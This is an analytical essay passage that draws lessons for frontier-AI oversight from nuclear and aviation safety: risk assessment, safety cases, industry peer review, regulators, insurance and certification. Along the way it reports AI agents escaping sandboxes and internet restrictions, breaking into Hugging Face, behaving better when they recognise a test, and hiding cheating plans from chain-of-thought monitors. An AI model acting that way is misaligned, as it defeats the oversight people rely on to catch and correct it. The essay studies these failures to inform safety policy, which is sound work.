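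Faster publication solves only part of the problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, and thousands of them have worked for decades towards a shared account of why it is warming. The companies that build frontier models, however, hold much of the evidence about them, and researchers disagree about basic questions such as how likely loss of control is. A panel can report that disagreement accurately, but it cannot produce a consensus by meeting more often. It would gain more from access to unreleased models and developers' incident records than from a shorter publication cycle.

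Neither AI body is meant to tell governments what to do. The UN panel's mandate calls for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", which follows the IPCC's practice and protects the scientists from accusations of being political. Governments have had years to argue over a response after each climate report, but with AI they may have only months. A finding of serious danger would therefore be much more useful if they had already agreed how to respond to it.

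## Nuclear power and industrial safety

In the 1960s, American utilities wanted to build nuclear reactors near cities, and someone had to judge the danger. Flood engineers can estimate the chance of a large flood from a record of smaller ones, but reactor engineers had no record of small meltdowns, so they calculated the frequency of an accident from the reliability of the plant's parts. Advice on frontier AI now often draws on that method and on the institutions that the American nuclear industry and government built around reactors.

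### Calculating an accident nobody has seen

The method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with a fault such as a burst pipe. Engineers then draw a diagram called an event tree, which branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years, and each of two safeguards fails once in every 100 times it is needed.

| After the fault | Yearly rate | How often |
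|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard works | 0.01 × 0.99 | About once in 100 years |
| The first fails, the second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | About once in 10,000 years |
| Both fail, causing an accident | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in a million years |

Checking the last figure would take a million years, but the near misses in the middle row provide a partial test. Two of them in a plant's first decade would show that the estimates were badly wrong.

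The million-year figure also depends on the safeguards failing independently. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the basement where both pumps stand, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. The accident would then happen about once in 93,000 years, almost eleven times as often. Adding a third safeguard in the same basement would improve this only to about once in 100,000 years. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was such a shared cause, flooding backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once.

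The first full probabilistic assessment of reactor accidents, the *Reactor Safety Study* that Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, appeared in 1975. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and reviewers soon complained that it understated its uncertainty. Five large commercial reactors have since had severe meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The designs varied and five is a small number, but the record gives no reason to think the 1975 estimate was too high. The study was more useful for ranking dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk, and a combination of the two led to the meltdown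 at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### Failures missing from the tree

Engineers can include a fault in an event tree only if someone has thought of it, and can calculate the probability of a branch only if they know the failure rate of every safeguard on it. Some AI failures meet both conditions, with rates that developers could measure. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, tries something forbidden once in 1,000 tasks. If its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) fails to stop it one time in 100, and a monitoring program misses it one time in 100, the result would be one harmful act in ten million tasks, or one every ten days for a company that runs a million tasks a day.

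Failures that nobody has listed are the harder problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited use. An event tree drawn up before these failures would have omitted them, and its estimate of the total risk would have been too low by an unknown amount.

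Failure rates for AI models are also unstable. A valve design may stay in use for decades, but developers replace models within months. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use, and an AI agent, unlike a valve, may look for a way around a safeguard.

Saboteurs are the one adaptive opponent nuclear regulators face, and regulators do not rely on a calculated probability of attack to guard against them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and inside help, and tests the guards with a mock attack force. Tests of frontier models resemble this approach more than an event tree. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, says that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems. If they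 fail, OpenAI learns that its defences held against those models, but it does not learn a failure rate, and a stronger model may do better.

### How safe is safe enough

A calculated accident rate is of little use until somebody decides what rate is acceptable. In 1986 the NRC set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, and no more than a thousandth to the risk of dying of cancer. Because engineers can't measure these risks directly, the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. A reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity should happen less than once in 100,000. If a country had a hundred reactors that each only just met the first benchmark, it should expect one damaged core a century.

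*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's study for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing it against the technology's benefits, and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies mostly set their own limits, and Özcan finds that both the limits and the companies' promised responses to reaching them are loosely defined.

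Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung explained in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) why copying the reactor targets is difficult. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold might state that the model must not be able to carry out such an attack without expert help. People care about the risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably, whereas testers can observe a capability. The three therefore advised companies to choose risk thresholds first, derive capability thresholds from them, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable risk.

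This is sensible, but someone must still judge how much risk a model's test results imply, and reactor engineers can partly replace that judgement with data. Two experts can agree on the acceptable risk and on the test results, yet disagree about how many attackers would use the model's ability and how many hospitals would withstand them. With a public risk target, a company would at least have to write down its assumptions about this. Without one, the company that wants to release the model also decides how much risk other people should accept.

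### Layers that fail together

Reactor designers have always supplemented calculation with defence in depth, putting several safeguards in series so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. The ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. Metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and in most designs a concrete containment building encloses the vessel. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity in. The reactor at Chernobyl had no full containment building.

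OpenAI has adopted the term and the practice. It organises its protections in four layers and relies on different ones at different stages. During training, it trusts a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) the least, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, alignment and controls on the wider system matter more.

The basement problem also arises here, though it is harder to see. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting, and can catch a model that writes down a plan to cheat. But if the automated graders that reward the model during training also read this reasoning, the model might learn to leave its plans out. The same training would then have damaged the model's behaviour and made the monitor less able to detect the damage. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 therefore recommend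 that graders not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A monitor built from the same model as the agent could also share its blind spots, so the two layers would offer little more protection than one.

The psychologist James Reason pointed out that layers of safeguards can also hide flaws, because when a later safeguard catches an error, the flaw in the earlier one may go unnoticed for years. AI developers who rely on several layers need to record every time only the last one worked.

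### Normal accidents and careful organisations

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 when pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, although it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated.

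The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however conscientious their staff are. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another too fast for anyone to work out what is happening. Extra safeguards may add more parts that can interact. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill the rest of it carries on. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so its faults are easy to see. Perrow thought reactors were both complex and tightly coupled, and wanted to close them.

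A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had far fewer accidents than their dangers suggested. The staff rehearsed constantly, reported their own errors without fear of punishment, and let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. These "high reliability" organisations also had generous budgets and technology that changed slowly. Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected high reliability theory to fare better, but found a series of near accidents that fitted Perrow's theory.

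For AI agents, Perrow's theory implies that accidents will continue after each repair and will keep taking new forms, since agents act within seconds and have access to many other programs. High reliability theory implies that a developer which studies its incidents seriously should see fewer of them. There is little evidence so far. OpenAI rebuilt its containment after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a further incident that September, in which an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. Perrow would expect this kind of surprise, but the company also noticed it and paused training on its most capable models, as a high reliability organisation should. It would take several years of incident reports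 to tell whether new kinds of failure are becoming rarer.

Perrow's theory also suggests loosening the coupling, a practical remedy short of closure. OpenAI has moved in this direction and now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. A delay before an agent can move money or delete data would also loosen the coupling. Neither theory, however, is much help to developers with a component that, unlike the valve at Three Mile Island, pursues its own aims and may try to deceive people.

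### Safety cases

A developer with excellent layers of protection may still need to convince an outsider that they are enough. In several industries, the company must do this in writing, with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators had long required safety cases from nuclear sites, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil after 167 people died in the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire.

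A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. For a frontier model, the claim might be that amateurs can't use it to shut down a hospital's network. The argument might be that an attack requires five steps, that the model fails at two of them, and that an amateur could not do those two alone. The evidence would include test results on the two steps, and records showing that the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. This structure helps a critic find the weak point, which here is probably the assumption that there is no easier route than those five steps.

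In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. As models improve, the argument from inability will fail first, and the other three rest on less mature science. Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that companies could already use safety cases in their own decisions and that governments could later require them. They noted that safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best, and let the developer choose how to meet it.

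OpenAI took up safety cases in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which its *Safety Systems* page lists as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks, but not deployment. According to The Indian Express, they recommend cleaning up the training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and installing alarms that can pause a training run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity. By November it counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

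Experience in other industries gives a reason for caution about safety cases. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The compilers of the case had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, so they ended up documenting what everybody already believed. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that people would use, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

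The engineer Nancy Leveson has since objected that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. A frontier AI developer has more at stake in the conclusion than the Nimrod team had, and it also has a release date to meet. One remedy is to pay a second team to write a case that the model is dangerous, and to show both documents to whoever decides whether to release it.

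### Hostages of each other

The operators at Three Mile Island could have known that the valve might stick open, because the same type had done so at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. Operators there spotted the problem in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to other plants. In late 1979 the utilities therefore founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

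About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, interview them, and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and privately tells the utility what to fix.

INPO can neither fine a plant nor close it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why utilities obey it anyway. After Three Mile Island, they knew that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives learn how each plant scored, and none wants to rank last in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades. INPO also has the backing of the NRC, which can close plants. For years INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC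 shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

American reactors went from producing less than 60 per cent of their potential output around 1980 to about 90 per cent in the 2000s, and they had far fewer emergency shutdowns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was only partly responsible for this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and specialist companies bought badly run plants.

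David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), proposed a similar body for AI in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He distinguishes between regulation that learns about new risks and regulation that punishes rule-breakers, and thinks INPO succeeded by keeping to the first. A few large firms working in the United States would start the new body, and others would join later. It would employ its own well-paid engineers, because AI companies would be reluctant to lend key staff to competitors, and he warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* likewise describes AI companies as hostages of one another, since one firm's recklessness pushes the others to follow and a disaster at one would hurt them all.

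The comparison holds here, but AI companies are worse placed than the utilities were in two respects. First, most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing by sharing a technique that made a reactor in Ohio run better. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Second, self-regulating firms behave partly because they fear government intervention, and Victor himself suspects that the American government can no longer credibly threaten it. Peach Bottom supports his concern. Reviewers had identified the problem there years before, but not much happened until the NRC used its power to close the plant. An AI equivalent of INPO without an equivalent of the NRC might produce excellent private reports that the worst performer ignores.

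### A commission and its inspectors

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC licenses reactors, writes binding rules and can order a plant to shut down. It also keeps its own inspectors at every plant, where they can go anywhere and talk to anyone. The operators pay for most of this work through compulsory fees, but they do not choose the inspectors.

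*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a similar American agency. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, would give it five members and powers to investigate, demand regular reports, write rules and impose fines, subject to the courts. It would report on the dangers within 90 days and could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models, the power that would make it most like the NRC. He would prefer an independent agency but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow one. A president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though no court could enforce the promise.

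The scholars in Hatz's review who studied the NRC mostly favoured adapting it for AI. They wanted one body with a clear mandate and technical expertise to oversee AI models from development onwards. Some would let private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, but have officials carry out the tests that matter most for safety.

No such agency exists, and companies have begun to admit inspectors voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) summarises it as a call for independent evaluators, common safety standards and international cooperation. The evaluators would be "embedded", working inside the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)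 gives the best argument for this. Outsiders used to test a model just before its release, but such a test could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

Anthropic acted on the proposal in October by giving six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Staff may speak to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must hold no shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions within narrow categories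 agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but the agreements with four evaluators that the company announced on 16 November are narrower than that commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo may explain the limits of its work in public, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it separately. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety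 researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called this a retreat from Altman's promise, and they seem to be right, judging by the published terms.

Victor went further, writing before either company had announced its terms that embedded evaluators do a job like INPO's but lack the independence it needs. METR's right to publish partly answers this objection, because a company can't quietly suppress a bad report. But that right doesn't settle who decides whether there will be a report at all. An AI company chooses its evaluators, defines what they may see, and can decline to renew the arrangement, so an evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to soften criticism. A nuclear plant's owner can't revoke an NRC inspector's access. Evaluators could have similar protection if a law guaranteed their access and a public body assigned them to companies.

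### Liability and insurance

Nuclear law also settles who pays after an accident. In 1957 American companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act now requires a plant's owner to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all American reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The total comes to about $16 billion, and beyond that Congress decides what to do. Each utility therefore also has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

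Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers alone would be liable for catastrophic events, whether or not they were negligent. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to act as a second regulator by studying the risks, monitoring their clients and pressing for stricter rules. Insurance would also let a small developer pay for more damage than its own assets could cover.

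Nuclear law makes a reactor's operator liable and shields its designer. Trout would instead put liability on the AI developer. This makes sense when a developer runs its model on its own computers, because it is then also the operator. It makes less sense when a customer gives an agent the passwords to a power grid, or downloads a model and removes its safeguards. If only the developer can be liable, such a customer has little reason to be careful. The ceiling on liability is also open to criticism, because it made reactors insurable by leaving the worst losses with the public, and such losses are the main reason for worrying about frontier AI. A common fund like the nuclear industry's would still be worth having for large but bounded disasters, such as a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a week.

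### When caution costs lives

Many people argue that safety rules made nuclear power too expensive and that the world burned coal instead. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl, mainly because coal pollutes the air. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. If that is roughly right, needless rules that stopped reactors from being built led to deaths, and no regulator had to answer for them because nobody can identify the victims. An AI regulator who delayed a model that would have sped up medical research would be in the same position.

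It is less clear how much of the expense came from safety rules. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, the years before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and interest rates were high. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about a third of the rise in the direct cost of containment buildings to safety requirements. Much of the wider increase came from engineering, supervision and falling productivity on site. Rule changes during construction were especially expensive because builders had to tear out finished work.

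This is a reason to settle the requirements for AI before a company starts an expensive training run, and to remove any that turn out to be useless. Sunstein's commission would have to weigh costs against benefits when it made rules, which gives some protection against repeating the mistake made with nuclear power. Weighing costs against benefits would help less with catastrophes, because nobody can estimate their probability well.

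The harm caution does also depends on what replaces the technology that regulators hold back. Coal replaced the missing reactors, and coal was worse. If strict rules stop a careful AI developer and a careless one abroad serves its customers instead, the public loses the careful developer's model and faces greater risk from the careless one's. If the rules delay a model by three months while its developer repairs the monitoring, customers keep using the previous model, and the loss is much smaller.

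## Aviation certification and accident investigation

People who want governments to regulate AI without stopping it often compare it to aviation. Airlines run a dangerous technology under strict rules, and flying has become far safer even as it has grown. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of the improvement is due to the authorities that approve each type of airliner before it carries passengers, and to the investigators who find out why aircraft crash. Proposals for AI have borrowed from both certification and accident investigation.

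### How an airliner gets its certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States in seven phases, according to its *How it Works* (2026). The manufacturer first briefs the agency and applies. The two then agree on which rules the design must meet, and the FAA writes special conditions for novel features that existing rules don't cover. Next, the manufacturer plans how it will show that the design meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA reviews the plan. The FAA also audits the factory, then checks that the prototypes match the design and oversees the flight tests. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design, and finally a production certificate, which lets the manufacturer build copies of it. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years.

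The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for an airliner's systems:

| Class of failure | Effect | How often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | No calculation needed |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
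| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with a few serious or fatal injuries | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours |

The billion-hour figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, not to the airliner as a whole. According to European guidance, serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to one in a billion hours.

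A design that meets the numerical safety target can still fail the review, because the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers have to assume that any one part will break in flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive.

### Three billion hours without a failure

No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by flying the aircraft. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester has to fly without a failure for so long that an aircraft with that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. This means that e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because t hours without a failure rule out rates above about 3/t. For a rate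 of one in a billion, t is three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The target itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that if a critical system only just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so a laxer target would mean regular crashes.

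For mechanical parts, engineers avoid the problem by analysing the design. They measure how often each part fails, which takes a feasible amount of testing, and combine the rates as reactor engineers do. They can also overload a wing until it breaks and infer that it will bear any smaller load.

Neither method works well for software, which doesn't wear out. A program's mistakes are there from the start and cause failures only on particular inputs, so a program that has survived heavy use may still fail under ordinary conditions. Having two teams write the program separately doesn't make the failures independent, because both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

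Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined whether finding and fixing bugs would get around this. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend had continued, removing 23 bugs would have brought the program up to the standard for flight software. But the last bugs appear so rarely that waiting for the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

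Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect. If a program has run for t hours without failing, such an observer should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer can therefore expect about a thousand more, and confidence in a billion hours must come from something other than the test.

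Aviation authorities certify flight software by how its makers developed it. The industry standard, DO-178, sets out how developers should specify, review and test code, with stricter steps for more critical functions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that nobody had collected good evidence of how much these practices reduce failures. Some experts they respected thought estimating failure probabilities for software was a waste of effort. Others thought it was right to certify by good practice, since nobody could prove that software would fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini wanted the uncertainty stated openly. If the evidence supports only modest confidence, a society can decline to use the system or make a political decision to accept a less demanding target.

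### Testing a model nobody designed line by line

A frontier model is harder to certify than flight software, which testers can check against a specification of the correct output. Aviation engineers can also analyze the software's design to assess situations that tests don't cover, but AI developers mostly can't do the same because nobody can yet predict from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation.

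AI developers have one advantage in that they can copy a model almost for free and test the copies in parallel. Showing that a chatbot does some harmful thing less than once in a billion conversations would take about three billion test conversations, which is expensive but possible for a large company. However, as Littlewood and Strigini noted once fast computers had made huge simulated tests practical, the doubt then shifts to whether the test setup and the program marking the answers are trustworthy. This doubt is serious for AI because users find new uses, attackers search for the one phrasing that defeats a safeguard, and a model may recognise a test. Three billion test conversations without any attacks would give almost no evidence of how the chatbot responds to attackers.

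A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini thought such figures too optimistic for software, since the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. This concern applies to frontier models because developers deliberately make each one different from the last.

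The rule about single failures carries over better because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the model is to fail. A developer would assume that an agent will eventually do the worst thing its access allows, and then show that permissions, sandboxes and monitors would prevent a catastrophe. Engineers can analyse these safeguards because they are largely conventional software. An agent able to delete both a hospital's records and their backups would fail the review. The rule helps little when the danger is information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because the developer can do nothing once a user has read the answer.

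### Amodei's proposal

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the American government to regulate frontier AI through an agency like the FAA. He thought cars, aeroplanes and drugs were the best comparison for current models because they are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly.

Amodei also said he had not asked for binding rules earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take. A detailed law might have missed the real ones. Under its own voluntary rules, the company had found that requirements that mattered little could take up nearly all the effort. It therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had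 since made the danger definite enough for binding rules.

Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. This power would cover only the four risks, to prevent political favouritism.

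Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

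The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking models. Under some of the options it offers lawmakers, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It could step in only if a developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It might also have to ask a court to order the remedy. These options are closer to a product recall than to a type certificate, because a model could be released unless someone showed that there was a problem, whereas an airliner stays on the ground until the FAA is satisfied.

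Amodei expects the aviation comparison to become outdated. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", threatening humanity and not just public safety, and may then need stricter measures than he proposes. He thinks it is too early to write those measures but wants governments to prepare to act faster. He does not say what evidence should trigger the stricter measures. An agency set up to approve products would also be poorly placed to recognise one that should not be built at all.

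### Objections to an FAA for AI

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already publishes much of what it wants to make compulsory and would have less to change than a competitor. But the revenue and spending thresholds exempt small firms, and the government could also block Anthropic's own models, as it did that same month with an export-control order. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to read its proposal closely, and a close reading suggests that the blocking power is, if anything, too weak.

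Speed is a harder problem, because developers replace frontier models within months, whereas an airliner sells for decades and its manufacturer can spend years on certification. A regulator could set a deadline for its own tests but might miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed framework on this point. That framework would make testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compulsory before release, but the centre could not block a model, and if it ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. Whether a model was fully tested before release would therefore depend on the centre's staffing.

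Aviation also treats accidents and attacks separately. A type certificate offers little protection against hijackers, and governments deal with them mainly by screening passengers. Cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of Amodei's four risks, involve people who want to do harm, so checking who gets access to a model's most dangerous abilities may matter as much as testing the model. Certification suits loss of control better, although a model, unlike an aircraft part, may work around the safeguards.

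A test before release would not prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is still working on it. Rules modeled closely on aviation's would be stricter than most AI proposals, since a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype. The equivalent for AI would be a permit to run a powerful new agent inside the company, with conditions on what it can access. Anthropic's framework goes part of the way by requiring risk reports to cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than those it sells.

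So far the essay has had little visible effect on legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. However, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that June a "de facto" licensing scheme.

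### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Critics of private evaluators can cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied for certification in January 2012 and received it in March 2017 as an amendment to the previous 737's certificate. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems to be climbing too steeply. The pilots pulled the nose up and the software pushed it down again. The software did what its specification required, but Boeing's safety analysis had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a malfunction within seconds, and so had not classed it as catastrophic. If it had, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe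 would have prevented Boeing from relying on one sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, a long-standing practice that saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists. The FAA points out that its own engineers and pilots tested MCAS in flight. But Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how it worked.

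An AI company that chose and paid its own evaluator could cause the same trouble. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund pay them. These measures would address the conflict of interest but would not help the evaluator find a wrong assumption. After the crashes, Congress had the FAA emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots must respond, and the agency gave Boeing's delegated employees a clear route to speak freely with its officials. An evaluator of AI models would similarly need to have the developer's assumptions in writing and to hear from the developer's engineers.

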